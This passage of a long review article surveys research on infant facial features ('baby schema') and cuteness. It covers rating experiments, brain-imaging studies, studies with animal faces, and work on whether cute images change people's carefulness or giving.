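The raters were American undergraduates with an average age of 19. One group of 62 rated how cute each baby was, and a different group of 44 rated how much the baby made them want to take care of it. Both used a five-point scale and saw each face for four seconds.

Women and men gave similar cuteness ratings, and both found the high versions cutest and the low versions least cute. Both also wanted to look after the low versions least. Women wanted to look after the high versions most, but men were no keener to look after them than to look after the unaltered babies.

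This is the earliest good evidence that liking and caregiving motivation can differ, though it rests on 19 men, and the men who rated care had not rated cuteness. Glocker and colleagues concluded that men and women perceive cuteness equally well but differ in how much it motivates them. *Female and male responses to cuteness, age and emotion in infant faces* (2010) instead reports that women were better at telling cuter infants from less cute ones, and attributes their stronger emotional response to this ability.

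Mothers responded to the altered faces much as the men had. In *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces*, Endendijk, Spencer and colleagues (2018) asked 33 Dutch mothers to rate, from 0 to 9, how cute each baby was and how willing they were to care for it. The mothers saw the faces of nine babies in three versions each.

| Mothers' average rating | High | Unaltered | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuteness | 5.81 | 5.82 | 4.75 |
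| Willingness to care | 5.79 | 5.88 | 5.07 |

The mothers preferred a normal baby to a low-schema version but did not prefer a high-schema version to a normal baby. The high and low versions also differed less in how willing mothers were to care for them than in how cute mothers found them, and mothers were fairly willing to care for even the least cute babies. Mothers who rated the babies cuter were usually more willing to care for them, with correlations between .71 and .81. Since they answered the two questions one after the other, some of that agreement may come from wanting to be consistent.

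The drawings left open whether the appeal of a feature keeps rising or peaks at some point. In these ratings, appeal had levelled off for the mothers by the time the face looked like an ordinary baby's, but for students without children it was still rising a little beyond that. None of these experiments altered the faces enough to find where appeal would start to fall.

A test that changed only eye size gave a similar result. In *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2022) enlarged or shrank the eyes in photographs of infants and adults by 15 percent and had 24 students choose the cuter face in each pair. Smaller eyes clearly made a face less cute. Yao and colleagues say in their summary that larger eyes also made faces cuter than unaltered ones throughout, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paired choices between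 adult faces.

Changing the eye size in a single face can therefore considerably affect how cute it looks, even though eye size had poorly predicted which of Hildebrandt's real babies people found cuter.

### The whole face

Glocker's method has become common. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, applied it to dogs and cats as well as babies. But the method uses six features that researchers chose in advance, and Kawaguchi and Waller object that such an experiment cannot show whether the list is complete or whether every feature on it is needed. The method also treats a face as a collection of separate parts. Glocker and colleagues had to leave out the cheeks and the curve of the forehead, both on Lorenz's list, because they had no good way to measure either in a photograph.

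The scores also depend on the standard of comparison, which is other babies of 7 to 13 months. A high score means that a baby has, say, a higher forehead than those babies, not that it looks younger or less like an adult. A feature could therefore make one baby cuter than another without distinguishing babies from adults.

*Data-driven* methods use people's ratings to determine which features to change, rather than having the researcher choose them first. In one version, people rate the cuteness of many unaltered faces. The researcher marks the same points on each face, then averages the cuter faces into one composite and the less cute faces into another. The difference between the composites shows how each point shifts as cuteness rises. Adding that difference to a new photograph makes the face cuter, and subtracting it makes the face less cute. Features that go together in real faces change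 together.

Researchers have also looked for the face shapes that go with high cuteness ratings. Kawaguchi and Waller describe one such study, in which the cuter infants had wider foreheads, smaller chins, round chubby features and big smiles. Lorenz's list includes the forehead and the chubbiness but not the smile, though Hildebrandt's raters had also stressed expression. Adults smile too, so part of what people call cuteness has little to do with looking like an infant.

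Other evidence also suggests that people respond to the face as a whole. *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which a facial disfigurement weakened the response to babies whose other features were unchanged. Under Lorenz's summation rule, the eyes and forehead should have kept their effect.

Data-driven methods start from cuteness ratings, so they can only find what makes a face cute. To find what makes people want to care for a baby, researchers would have to build the composites from ratings of that desire instead, and they might find different features.

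### Infant faces in the scanner

The best-known brain study of infant faces, *A specific and rapid neural signature for parental instinct* (Kringelbach and colleagues, 2008), compared responses to infant and adult faces. It used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active nerve cells and can time their activity to a few thousandths of a second. Twelve adults, seven of them women, saw unfamiliar faces for 300 milliseconds each. After about 130 milliseconds, infant faces, but not adult faces, produced a burst of activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps to register how rewarding something is.

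The brain reacted in an eighth of a second, too fast for anyone to think over what a baby needs. The experimenters matched the infant and adult faces for how pleasant and arousing they were, so unusually happy babies can't explain the result. But the experiment used baby schema in the categorical sense, so it can't show which difference between babies and adults the brain reacted to. Medical Xpress' *Parental instinct found in the brain* (2008) made a stronger claim in its headline than in its first sentence, which described "a possible basis for parental instinct".

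Most later studies had the same design or compared a mother's own child with someone else's. When Luo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2015, they found that only Glocker's group had altered the features by degree.

In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues showed their 51 faces to 16 women aged 20 to 28 who had no children. (The review by Luo and colleagues mistakenly lists them as mothers.) The women lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen to show where the brain is more active. Each face appeared for three seconds, and the women pressed a button to rate it "not very cute", "cute" or "very cute".

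Activity in four brain regions increased with baby schema. One was the *nucleus accumbens*, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people expect a reward. It responded more to the high versions than to the unaltered or low ones, but its responses to the unaltered and low versions did not reliably differ. Activity there also rose and fell with activity in the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces. Glocker and colleagues suggested that the fusiform gyrus picks out the infant features and passes this information to the accumbens, which gives it motivational value.

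In a study published in 2018, Bos, Spencer and Montoya of Utrecht University scanned 23 women without children as they looked at similar faces. Infant faces in general activated several reward regions. But according to *What a cute baby!* (Endendijk, Smit and colleagues, 2020), the low versions produced more activity than the high ones in the amygdala, which responds to things that matter to a person, pleasant or unpleasant. Glocker had found the opposite effect, in a different region.

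Endendijk and colleagues gave the same task to 23 mothers, who saw nine babies' faces in high, unaltered and low baby schema versions, each shown twice. The mothers again rated the low versions as less cute than the others, but the scans showed no difference between the three versions anywhere in the brain, including the accumbens.

The earlier study of 33 mothers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. It also found no difference between high and low versions in any of the four brain responses it measured. However, EEG is bad at detecting activity in deep structures like the accumbens, and each mother saw only nine faces of each kind.

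Endendijk and colleagues suggest that motherhood changes the response, so that a mother's brain may respond equally to all babies, which would benefit the less cute ones. The Utrecht women without children make this explanation less convincing. They did the same task with the same faces as the mothers in the scanner, and the effect reported for them also differed from Glocker's. The number of babies, 9 rather than 17, could explain the difference as well as motherhood could. Endendijk and colleagues call their own results preliminary, and Kawaguchi and Waller say that an effect of being a parent has yet to be demonstrated.

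The finding that the accumbens responds to the degree of baby schema comes from one experiment with 16 young women, and the two closest follow-ups give it little support. The more general finding that infant faces engage reward regions is better established because many groups have reported it.

### From reward to care

Glocker and colleagues ended their paper by saying they had explained "why we feel the urge to care for anything that resembles a baby". They reasoned that the accumbens drives people towards rewards, so a face that activates it must make people want to approach and look after the baby.

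But the accumbens is active in many situations. Glocker and colleagues mention expecting a reward, cooperating with others, giving to charity and forming social bonds. Activity there could mean that a woman wanted to pick the baby up, or only that she enjoyed the picture and wanted to keep looking at it. The women in the scanner rated only cuteness, so the study had no measure of care to compare with the activity.

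Reward regions also respond to babies who are not especially cute. In *Pictures of preterm infants elicit increased affective responses* (2020), the caudate, another reward region, responded more to premature babies than to full-term ones in people who described themselves as more nurturing. Premature babies need more care, but Kawaguchi and Waller cite evidence that people can find signs of premature birth off-putting. If so, something other than cuteness caused the stronger response.

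The EEG study was valuable because it measured brain responses and care in the same people, so it could test whether the two were related. Before the recording, each mother spent up to ten minutes looking at a picture book with her own child, aged two to six. Coders watched films of these sessions and scored how sensitively she responded to the child and how well she avoided interfering. The mothers also filled in a questionnaire about how tender and protective they felt towards children.

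The measures were mostly unrelated. Mothers who reported more tenderness had stronger early brain responses to infant faces, but they were no more sensitive with their own children. Neither how cute a mother found the babies nor how willing she said she was to look after them predicted her behaviour. Only a later brain response, linked to sustained attention, was related to behaviour, and mothers with a stronger response of this kind were more intrusive with their children.

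The study was small, and a child needs little protection during a quiet session with a picture book. A test with a distressed child might have had different results. Still, the mothers were caring for their own children, and neither their ratings of photographs nor their brain activity was a good indicator of how well they did it.

### Working to see a baby

Some researchers use a key-press task instead of brain scans. Participants can press keys to keep a picture on the screen or remove it, and the number of presses measures how much effort they will make to do so. This effort shows *wanting*, as distinct from *liking*, which participants report in ratings.

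According to Endendijk and colleagues, several studies have found that people work harder to see cute infants than less cute infants or adults. One study found that women who worked harder to see cute infants reported stronger maternal tendencies, while women who were better at telling cute infants from less cute ones did not. Effort to see an infant therefore seems more closely related to caregiving motivation than cuteness ratings are.

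Luo and colleagues describe a study that gave neutral-looking babies a temperament by pairing them with happy or sad expressions and sounds. People rated the mostly happy babies as cuter than before and worked harder to see them, but were less willing to work to see the mostly sad ones. A baby that cries a lot needs more looking after, so people made less effort for the babies who needed more. This shows that working to see a baby isn't the same as caring for it.

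Studies that ask people to choose between babies come a little closer to measuring giving. When adults had to decide which of two infants should get a toy, or which they would rather adopt, they favoured the cuter one. This shows which baby adults put first when they can pick only one, but not that they would neglect the other, and the participants didn't have to care for either baby.

Hormones may affect how strongly people respond. Luo and colleagues conclude that oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and bonding, has the strongest link to attention and attraction to infants, in men as well as women, though attention and attraction are not the same as care. To explore why some people respond more than others, Spencer, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2024), in *Facing infant cuteness*, studied how sensitivity to infant features relates to nurturing motivation and to chemical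 marks on the genes of the oxytocin system in 81 women without children. Upbringing matters too, since adults who grew up with siblings like infant faces more than those who did not.

### Fast and slow responses

In 2016 Kringelbach and colleagues proposed a wider theory of cuteness, in which a baby's smell and sounds, such as laughter, make it cute as well as its looks. In their account, the fast response that MEG had detected gives the baby privileged access to an adult's attention, and slower processes involved in caregiving follow.

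The theory has two advantages over Lorenz's. It covers more of what a parent experiences, since a baby in someone's arms is warm, makes noise and has a smell. The experiment with happy and sad sounds suggests that people combine what they hear with what they see. The theory also doesn't require tenderness and care to occur together. A cue could attract an adult's attention in a fraction of a second, and what the adult did next would depend on slower judgments about what the baby needs and whose job it is to help.

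The evidence is much better for the fast part of the theory than for the slow part. The EEG study partly fits, since only a later brain response was correlated with how mothers behaved. But the theory requires the slower processes to lead to good care, and in that study mothers with a stronger late response interfered more.

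## The same features in animal faces, 2011 to 2025

The experiments with altered photographs showed that infant-like proportions can make a human baby more appealing. Lorenz thought the same proportions would also make animals appealing, even those nobody mistakes for babies, such as lapdogs and adult robins. Since 2011 several research groups have tested this with photographs of animals, but most asked how cute or attractive the animals looked, and few asked about care.

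### Ratings of pets and babies

Archer and Monton (2011), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, collected ratings from 163 people recruited through a veterinary surgery, a leisure centre, and Monton's friends and family. Three quarters of the participants owned a dog or a cat. They rated the attractiveness of 18 photographs, two in each of nine categories, on a scale from 1 to 7. Archer and Monton had picked some of the adult animals and teddy bears for their large eyes, high foreheads and small chins, and others because they lacked these features.

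They also calculated an index for each face by dividing the distance from the crown to the eyes by the distance from the eyes to the chin. A higher index means a higher forehead.

| Faces | Average attractiveness | Index of each face |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies | 5.66 | 0.82, 1.00 |
| Human infants | 5.64 | 1.66, 1.35 |
| Kittens | 5.41 | 1.08, 1.40 |
| Adult dogs with infant features | 5.16 | 1.00, 0.91 |
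| Adult dogs without | 4.91 | 0.65, 0.37 |
| Adult cats with infant features | 4.64 | 0.81, 0.68 |
| Teddy bears with infant features | 4.24 | 1.37, 1.04 |
| Teddy bears without | 3.93 | 0.73, 0.45 |
| Adult cats without | 3.37 | 0.57, 0.51 |

Adult dogs, adult cats and teddy bears received higher ratings with infant features than without. The difference was large for cats and small for dogs, and for teddy bears it came entirely from one of the two pairs. Across all 18 photographs, the index and the ratings correlated at .60.

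The index explains much less when comparing different kinds of faces. Both teddy bears with infant features have higher foreheads than either puppy, yet people found them less attractive than the adult dogs chosen for their lack of infant features. People apparently like dogs regardless of forehead height. With only two photographs per category, the cats with infant features may also have been prettier for other reasons.

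Pet owners also rated pets higher than other people did, whether or not the pets had infant features. Parents found the human babies more attractive than non-parents did, but the two groups' ratings of the animals did not differ. Women rated the pets with infant features higher than men did, and the babies slightly higher, though the difference for babies was small enough to be chance. If people liked pets only because pets trigger a response meant for babies, we would expect the sexes to differ at least as much in their ratings of babies.

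Little (2012), in *Manipulation of infant-like traits affects perceived cuteness*, used the difference between adult and infant human faces to edit photographs of babies, human adults and cats so that they looked more infant-like or more adult-like. Editing the same photograph avoids the problem of comparing a pretty cat with a plain one. People rated the infant-like versions cuter, and the change had a similar effect on all three kinds of face. Cats therefore looked cuter when their faces were closer in shape to a human baby's. The experiment did not test whether they would also look cuter if their faces were more like a kitten's.

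Borgi and colleagues used Glocker's method to make high and low baby schema versions of 24 faces: four each of babies, human adults, puppies, adult dogs, kittens and adult cats. 32 British children aged three to six and 58 students rated the pictures for cuteness on a five-point scale. The children answered aloud or pointed to one of five silhouettes whose hands showed increasing amounts. Before rating, each child had to explain what "cute" meant. The most common acceptable answers were "pretty", "nice", "small", "fluffy" and "adorable", so even the children who understood the word were not all rating the same thing.

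Overall, both groups found the high versions cuter, but the effect was small, and its size did not reliably differ between species. The students rated the high versions of human babies 0.6 points above the low ones. For the animals the difference was never more than 0.3, and the students rated the high versions of the kittens slightly below the low ones (3.8 against 3.9). With only four faces of each kind, the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference between species. Children gave both versions of the adult dogs an average of 3.7, more than they gave even the high versions of the babies.

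Another 50 children looked at the two versions side by side for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. On average they looked longer at the high version, whatever the species. Most of the difference came from the pictures of adults, and the children showed no preference for babies, puppies or kittens. Borgi and colleagues suggest that small children may not yet notice subtle differences between young faces. They also acknowledge that children may stare at a grown man with a baby's proportions because he looks odd. The children in the rating experiment, who saw one picture at a time, looked no longer at the high versions than at the low ones, although they spent more of that time on the eyes.

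### What puppies do to babies

People might find puppies and babies cute for unrelated reasons and use one word for both. *Perceptual after-effects* offer a way to check. After someone watches a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards, because the visual system has adjusted to downward motion and treats it as normal. Faces produce after-effects too. After a series of young faces, the next face looks older than it otherwise would. The usual explanation is that people judge a face against a stored average, which shifts temporarily towards the faces they have just seen.

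After-effects can therefore help show which things people judge against the same average. If people judge babies and puppies against the same average, looking at very cute puppies should make the next baby look less cute. If they use separate averages, it should change how the next puppy looks but not how the next baby looks.

Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, first established that cuteness has an after-effect. They made 32 test faces by blending photographs of cute and less cute babies in various proportions. In one session, 24 students looked twice at each of five very cute babies, for four seconds each time, and then rated the cuteness of the test faces from 1 to 6. Two of the five babies reappeared before every test face to maintain the effect. In the other session, the students did the same with five babies whom earlier raters had found the least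 cute. The test faces received an average rating of 3.29 after the cute babies and 4.03 after the least cute ones.

Then 24 new students did the same task, but looked at puppies before rating the babies. The babies' average rating was 3.21 after cute puppies and 3.36 after less cute ones. The effect carried over from dogs to humans, at about a fifth of its previous size.

Golle and colleagues concluded that one mechanism codes cuteness in both species. Their result favours some shared step, but that step may come when people rate a face, after they have perceived it. A student who has just seen five adorable puppies might see the next baby exactly as before and still rate it lower. Showing people beautiful and ugly cars before the babies would help to rule this out, since cars with no infant features shouldn't change how a baby's face looks.

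An earlier experiment on eye spacing found that the after-effect did not carry over between human and monkey faces, which its researchers took as a sign that the brain represents the faces of different species separately. If the after-effect for eye spacing stays within a species while the one for cuteness carries over, people could be making the same overall judgement of cuteness about babies and puppies rather than processing particular features in the same way. Golle and colleagues chose their faces by cuteness ratings, and they say their findings can't show which features make a face cute. They nonetheless suggest that people have a general instinct to look after newborns of any species, though they didn't ask the students about care.

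### Scans of people looking at animals

Brain imaging might show whether an animal's face affects people the way a child's does, or whether people just call both cute. *Pet Face* (Borgi and Cirulli, 2016) reviews the few relevant studies. In the best known, Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) used fMRI to scan mothers as they looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both kinds of picture increased activity in brain regions involved in emotion, reward, affiliation, memory, face processing and social understanding.

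The child's picture activated further reward regions, which other researchers have linked to romantic love and to the bond between mother and infant. The dog's picture produced more activity than the child's in regions that process faces and social information. Stoeckel and colleagues suggested that owners rely more on a dog's face because a dog can't talk.

The overlap between child and dog is what one would expect if people become attached to their pets, so it is weak evidence about baby schema. A mother recognises, remembers and loves both her child and her dog, and any of these could explain activity in regions for memory, reward or affiliation. Her own dog might have produced the same overlap even if it had a long snout and small eyes. To isolate the effect of infant-like features, the experimenters would have had to show her pictures of unfamiliar dogs whose facial proportions they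 had altered.

Studies of unfamiliar faces suggest that some responses are specific to human infants. In 2012 Caria and colleagues found that human infant faces, more than animal faces, activated brain circuits that prepare an adult to communicate. Brosch and colleagues had earlier measured attention with a *dot-probe task*, in which two faces appear briefly and a target then replaces one of them. People respond faster to the target if they were already attending to that side. Human infant faces drew attention in this task, but the faces of young dogs and cats did not.

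People can therefore find a puppy as attractive as a baby without their brains treating the two alike. Familiarity also complicates these results, because adults read human faces all their lives and have far more practice communicating with people than with kittens. Borgi and Cirulli add that most such experiments did not measure how infant-like the faces were, so the human babies may have had more baby schema than the animals.

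Photographs also leave out the movement of a dog's face. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues in Japan found that dogs' gazing at their owners was associated with higher levels of oxytocin in the owners' urine. The rise made the owners more affectionate towards their dogs, and the dogs' own oxytocin then rose too. Hand-raised wolves and the people who raised them did not show this loop. A dog's long gaze may strengthen its bond with its owner more than the height of its forehead does.

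### What young animals look like

These experiments mostly applied a list of human baby features to other species. Borgi and colleagues' measurements show how well the list fits. Before editing any pictures, they scaled every head to a height of 600 pixels and measured 20 faces of each kind.

| Measure (young / adult) | Humans | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face width, pixels | 392 / 365 | 480 / 436 | 688 / 589 |
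| Forehead, share of head height | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| Eye width, share of face width | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Nose length, share of head height | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.29 |
| Nose width, share of face width | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
| Mouth width, share of face width | 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.35 / 0.41 |

Puppies and kittens have most of the features on the list, including wider faces, higher foreheads and shorter noses than adult dogs and cats. The exception is large eyes, perhaps the most famous feature. Relative to the face, puppies' eyes are no wider than adult dogs' eyes, and kittens' eyes are slightly narrower than adult cats' eyes. When the experimenters enlarged a kitten's eyes to raise its baby schema, they made the eyes less like a kitten's and more like a human baby's.

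Part of this depends on what the eyes are measured against. Kittens have very wide faces, so dividing eye size by face width makes their eyes look small. Relative to the height of the head, a kitten's eye is roughly 103 pixels on these averages and an adult cat's is roughly 94. A viewer who compares the eyes with the whole head could reasonably say that kittens have big eyes. The method does not measure eye size relative to the whole head, and nobody knows which comparison people make when they look at a cat.

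The score worked less well for monkeys. Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study in which researchers took the same measurements of Barbary macaques and asked people for their first impressions. The researchers expected macaques with more baby schema to look younger and cuter. The score was unrelated to how young or cute the macaques looked to people, though people thought the higher-scoring animals looked healthier and more female.

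Kawaguchi, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the baby schema by a geometric morphometric analysis*, derived a list of infant features from the faces of young animals instead of starting with one. They used frontal photographs of eight infants and eight adults from each of five great ape species: humans, chimpanzees, bonobos, mountain gorillas and Bornean orangutans. One of the researchers marked the same 97 points around the eyes, nose, mouth, brow and chin on each of the 80 faces. Software then shifted, turned and resized the faces until the points matched as closely as possible, which left only differences in shape. A statistical method sorted these differences into *components*, sets of changes that tend to occur together.

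Two components separated infants from adults particularly well. Faces that scored high on the first were round and short, with relatively large eyes. Using only this score, a program could tell infants from adults 81 percent of the time across the five species. The second component described a top-heavy face, like a triangle standing on its point, again with relatively large eyes. Classification using this component was correct 78 percent of the time.

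Infant apes therefore share features that resemble Lorenz's list, though the match isn't perfect. The first component did not reliably indicate age in chimpanzees, nor did the second in humans, although both differences were in the expected direction. Kawaguchi and colleagues found no clear evidence that infants have smaller noses and mouths, the two features that later writers added to Lorenz's list. They also had to leave out the outline of the head above the chin, because hair hides it in the other apes, so they could only infer the domed forehead from the top-heavy shape of the rest of the face.

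The large eyes always came with either a round face or a top-heavy one. Kawaguchi and colleagues suggest that this is why eye size alone is such a poor guide to how cute a real baby looks.

Human infants were also unusual among the apes, with rounder and less top-heavy faces than the others, perhaps because of their fat cheeks. Their features were further apart than those of human adults, while infant bonobos and orangutans had features closer together than adults of their species. Lorenz had noticed some of this, writing that young monkeys and apes, with their long snouts and sunken cheeks, look cute to very few people.

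### Chicks and hatchlings

Birds and reptiles are a harder test of baby schema than mammals. Mammals share much of their early development, so one might expect some likeness between a baby and a puppy. Kruger (2015), in *Non-Mammalian Infants Requiring Parental Care Elicit Greater Human Caregiving Reactions*, showed 172 American students photographs of eight young birds and reptiles. Newly hatched terns, gulls and penguins depend on their parents for food, and crocodiles guard their hatchlings. The other four species (two megapodes, a duck that lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and a lizard) get no parental care after hatching. Kruger expected the dependent young to look more infant-like and to make people more willing to look after them.

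People rated how infant-like each animal seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The three dependent birds averaged between 59 and 73, and the three independent ones between 35 and 44. The crocodile scored 45 and the lizard 26. People also wanted to hold the dependent species more, and said they would be more likely to take one in if they found it alone. Kruger read this as support for Lorenz, since the animals that needed care were the ones people wanted to care for.

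The crocodile fits less well. It did better than the lizard, but people were no keener to hold it than to hold the independent birds, whose parents ignore them. Kruger also did not measure facial features such as forehead size. The "infant-like" score averaged ratings of how attractive, cute, helpless, young, dependent and immature each animal seemed, and each species appeared in only one photograph. Fluffy down, a wobbly posture or familiarity with the animal could have produced the same ratings. More than half of the students recognised the penguin, but hardly any could name the tern or the gull.

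Kruger's figures also allow a comparison between appeal and need. The students thought the gull less likely than the penguin to survive alone (31 against 39), yet they said they were less likely to take it in (32 against 56). Those answers match their wish to hold each bird (41 for the gull, 78 for the penguin) much better than their estimate of which one needed help, though two pictures prove little. They didn't expect the penguin to enjoy being held much, rating its appreciation at only 40.

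Kawaguchi and Waller point out that wild gulls and crocodiles can't have evolved their looks to attract human care. Human ratings can't show whether those looks attract care from other gulls and crocodiles.

### Inborn or learned

Lorenz thought the human response was inborn, but the evidence from young children is mixed. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which preschool children and adults largely agreed on the cuteness of humans, chimpanzees, rabbits, dogs and cats at different ages. The children in the experiments by Borgi and colleagues were as young as three. But four-year-olds had shown no preference for baby-featured teddy bears, and babies of three and a half and six months look longer at an adult's face than at another baby's, which makes sense because they need adults to feed them.

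The age at which the response appears can't show by itself whether it is inborn. A three-year-old has already seen many picture books, soft toys and adults cooing over prams, so even an early response could be learned. A response that appears only at thirteen could still be inborn, as beard growth is. Comparing people who grew up seeing different things is more informative, but until recently nearly all participants came from large industrial societies.

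*Cultural Variability in Baby-Schema Perception* (Michael and Haun, 2025) compared urban Germans with the Batek and the Temiar, two Indigenous peoples in Malaysia who live in small communities. Participants saw pairs of human or cat faces that differed only in baby schema and chose which face was more likable, cuter, younger or healthier. The Germans picked the face with more baby schema on all four measures. These effects were weaker or absent among the Batek and Temiar.

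This is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that everyone responds to these features, though it is unclear exactly what it challenges. The Batek and Temiar participants were also worse at telling the two versions apart in a control task, and people can't prefer a higher forehead if they don't notice the difference. They may have had less practice with photographs of faces, or with faces like these. Michael and Haun plan to test whether it matters that the face belongs to the viewer's own group. The report is a one-page conference abstract without effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap these explanations would have to account for.

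Even so, the result fits poorly with a strict reading of Lorenz. A releasing mechanism that responds to dolls and robins should also respond to an unfamiliar photograph. Batek and Temiar parents raise children too, so parental care does not seem to require a preference for the more infant-like version of a stranger's face. The eye tracking did not support Lorenz either, since where people looked varied between the cultures but hardly at all with how infant-like the faces were.

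### Other animals as observers

If the response is evolutionarily old, other primates might share it. Most of the evidence Kawaguchi and Waller review compares infants with adults, and so uses baby schema in the categorical sense. Common marmosets learned to press a lever for a view of a model cast from a two-day-old infant. Infant rhesus macaques also worked to see pictures of infants, but chimpanzees in a similar task did not. When free to look where they chose, chimpanzees and several kinds of monkey looked longer at infants of their own species than at adults, but bonobos did not. In tasks like the dot-probe, which measure quick shifts of attention, neither Japanese macaques nor chimpanzees favoured infants.

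Monkeys can also be drawn to the infants of another species, as humans are to puppies. Golle and colleagues cite a study in which adult female Japanese macaques looked longer at infant Campbell's monkeys than at adult ones.

These animals may be responding to something other than the shape of the face, such as its colour. Infant chimpanzees have paler skin than adults. When researchers removed the infant colouring from photographs, chimpanzees spent much less time looking at the infants. In another experiment, they relied more on colour than on shape to tell infants from adults. Lorenz's list doesn't include a pale face, but it would work well as a cue for chimpanzee parents. In rhesus macaques, one study found that females preferred faces with newborn colouring and a later one did not, perhaps because the first used live infants with dyed faces and the second used edited pictures.

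Kawaguchi and colleagues propose a way to look for a link between infant faces and care. If immature faces encourage others to help, infants should have more immature faces in species where many group members look after the young. The same should be true in species where adults are more likely to kill infants. So far nobody has made these comparisons. As far as Kawaguchi and Waller know, nobody has tested whether a monkey or ape responds more strongly to an infant with a higher forehead and larger eyes than to another infant of the same age, or whether a mother of any non-human species is less likely to abandon an infant with those features.

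## What cuteness makes people do for animals, 2009 to 2026

Lorenz made a claim about how people would act, but in most of the experiments so far, people only rated faces. Since 2009 researchers have measured outcomes closer to action, such as how steadily people use tweezers after seeing a puppy, which of two animals they would adopt, and whether a steak still appeals to them after seeing a calf. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and no animal was helped or harmed as a result. Donations, shelter adoptions and dog breeding involve real decisions, but it is harder to tell what caused them.

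### Steadier hands

Handling a baby takes a light touch, so if cuteness exists to get babies looked after, seeing something cute might make people move more carefully even when no baby is present. Sherman, Haidt and Coan (2009), in *Viewing Cute Images Increases Behavioral Carefulness*, tested this with *Operation*, a children's game in which players use tweezers to lift plastic body parts out of a patient on a board without touching the sides of the holes. People played once, watched a slideshow and played again. The slideshow began and ended with pictures of houses. In between, some people saw puppies and kittens and others saw adult dogs and cats.

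People who had seen the young animals did better in the second game, a moderate effect of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Their grip strength did not change, according to Scientific American's *Monday Pets*.

A Japanese team, Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues (2012), repeated the experiment and also timed the participants. In *The Power of Kawaii*, 48 students tried to remove 14 pieces from a similar game before and after ranking seven pictures of animals. Those who ranked puppies and kittens removed 44 percent more pieces the second time and took 12 percent longer. Those who ranked adult animals removed 12 percent more pieces, and their time hardly changed. The two sets of pictures were equally pleasant and exciting, so a better mood doesn't easily explain the difference.

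The extra time suggested that cute pictures simply slow people down, perhaps as people slow their speech when talking to a baby. The pictures might also have made people keener to help the patient in the game. To test both ideas, Nittono and colleagues gave 48 other students a timed task with no patient. The students had three minutes to count how often a particular digit appeared in each of a series of 40-digit grids. They got 16 percent more right after seeing baby animals than before, compared with an improvement of just over 1 percent after seeing adult animals or appetising food. The cute pictures had therefore made people faster, even without a patient to help.

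In a third experiment, people saw large letters made of small letters and looked for a target letter that could appear at either size. People usually spot the large letter faster. This advantage shrank after they saw pictures of baby animals, which Nittono and colleagues took as a sign that cute things narrow attention to details. Narrower attention would help with both the tweezers task and the digit task. It is less clear that it would help someone looking after a toddler near a staircase, who also has to notice what is going on around the child.

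Other small studies have found similar effects. In one, 28 students played a dexterity game, and those who had seen baby animals improved, even in a later test under pressure. Another used basketball free throws. But Ziv and Fox (2022) found no such effect in *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, a larger study whose predictions they published in advance. Their 98 participants did two tasks online. In one, they had to press the key that matched the word "left" or "right", ignoring which side of the screen it appeared on. In the other, they had to switch between sorting shapes by colour and by form. Participants got faster with practice, whichever animals they had seen.

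The pictures in that study were a weak test, since people rated the young animals only slightly cuter than the adults (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). *The effects of viewing cute images* (Fox and Ziv, 2022), by the same researchers, fixed this with 164 participants and pictures of dogs only. The puppies scored 4.2 for cuteness and the adult dogs 2.7, but neither group of participants did better. The first study suggested that the effect might exist only in pet owners, but the second found no such effect in dog owners.

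Neither study used tweezers, so the original finding could still hold for tasks that need a steady hand. But the claim that cute pictures sharpen attention in general now looks doubtful. Nittono's digit search, the best evidence for it, had only 16 people in each group. The tweezer task also measured how carefully people worked, which is different from caring for someone.

### Toys, homes and money

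Golle, Probst and colleagues (2015), in *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species*, asked more directly about giving. They showed 180 white people pairs of faces, one of which earlier raters had found cuter. Each person saw only white infants, only African infants or only puppies. Participants first chose which of the two they would rather give a toy to, and then, from new pairs, which they would rather adopt. The table gives the chance that a typical participant picked the cuter face, calculated from the statistical model's coefficients.

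| Faces | Give a toy | Adopt |
|---|---|---|
| White infants | 76% | 77% |
| African infants | 70% | 80% |
| Puppies | 82% | 88% |

Cuteness therefore influenced the choice between puppies at least as much as the choice between babies. Men and women did not reliably differ. The choices were hypothetical, and participants could not ask to help whichever puppy needed it more.

Golle and colleagues also measured the faces using Glocker's method. As expected, the cute white infants had wider faces and higher foreheads than the less cute ones. But the cute puppies did not differ reliably from the less cute ones on any of the six measures, including forehead height and eye size, and their noses were slightly longer on average. The baby schema, as researchers usually measure it, therefore doesn't explain the cuteness that led people to choose these puppies.

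Health may have been part of the reason. Most of the same people also rated how often each infant or puppy was likely to be ill, and they found the sickly-looking ones less cute. Each extra point on the seven-point illness scale went with a cuteness rating about half a point lower for white infants and about a third of a point lower for puppies. Golle and colleagues suggest that people prefer cute infants because they look healthier and so would take fewer resources to raise. If so, cuteness leads people to help the infants who need it least.

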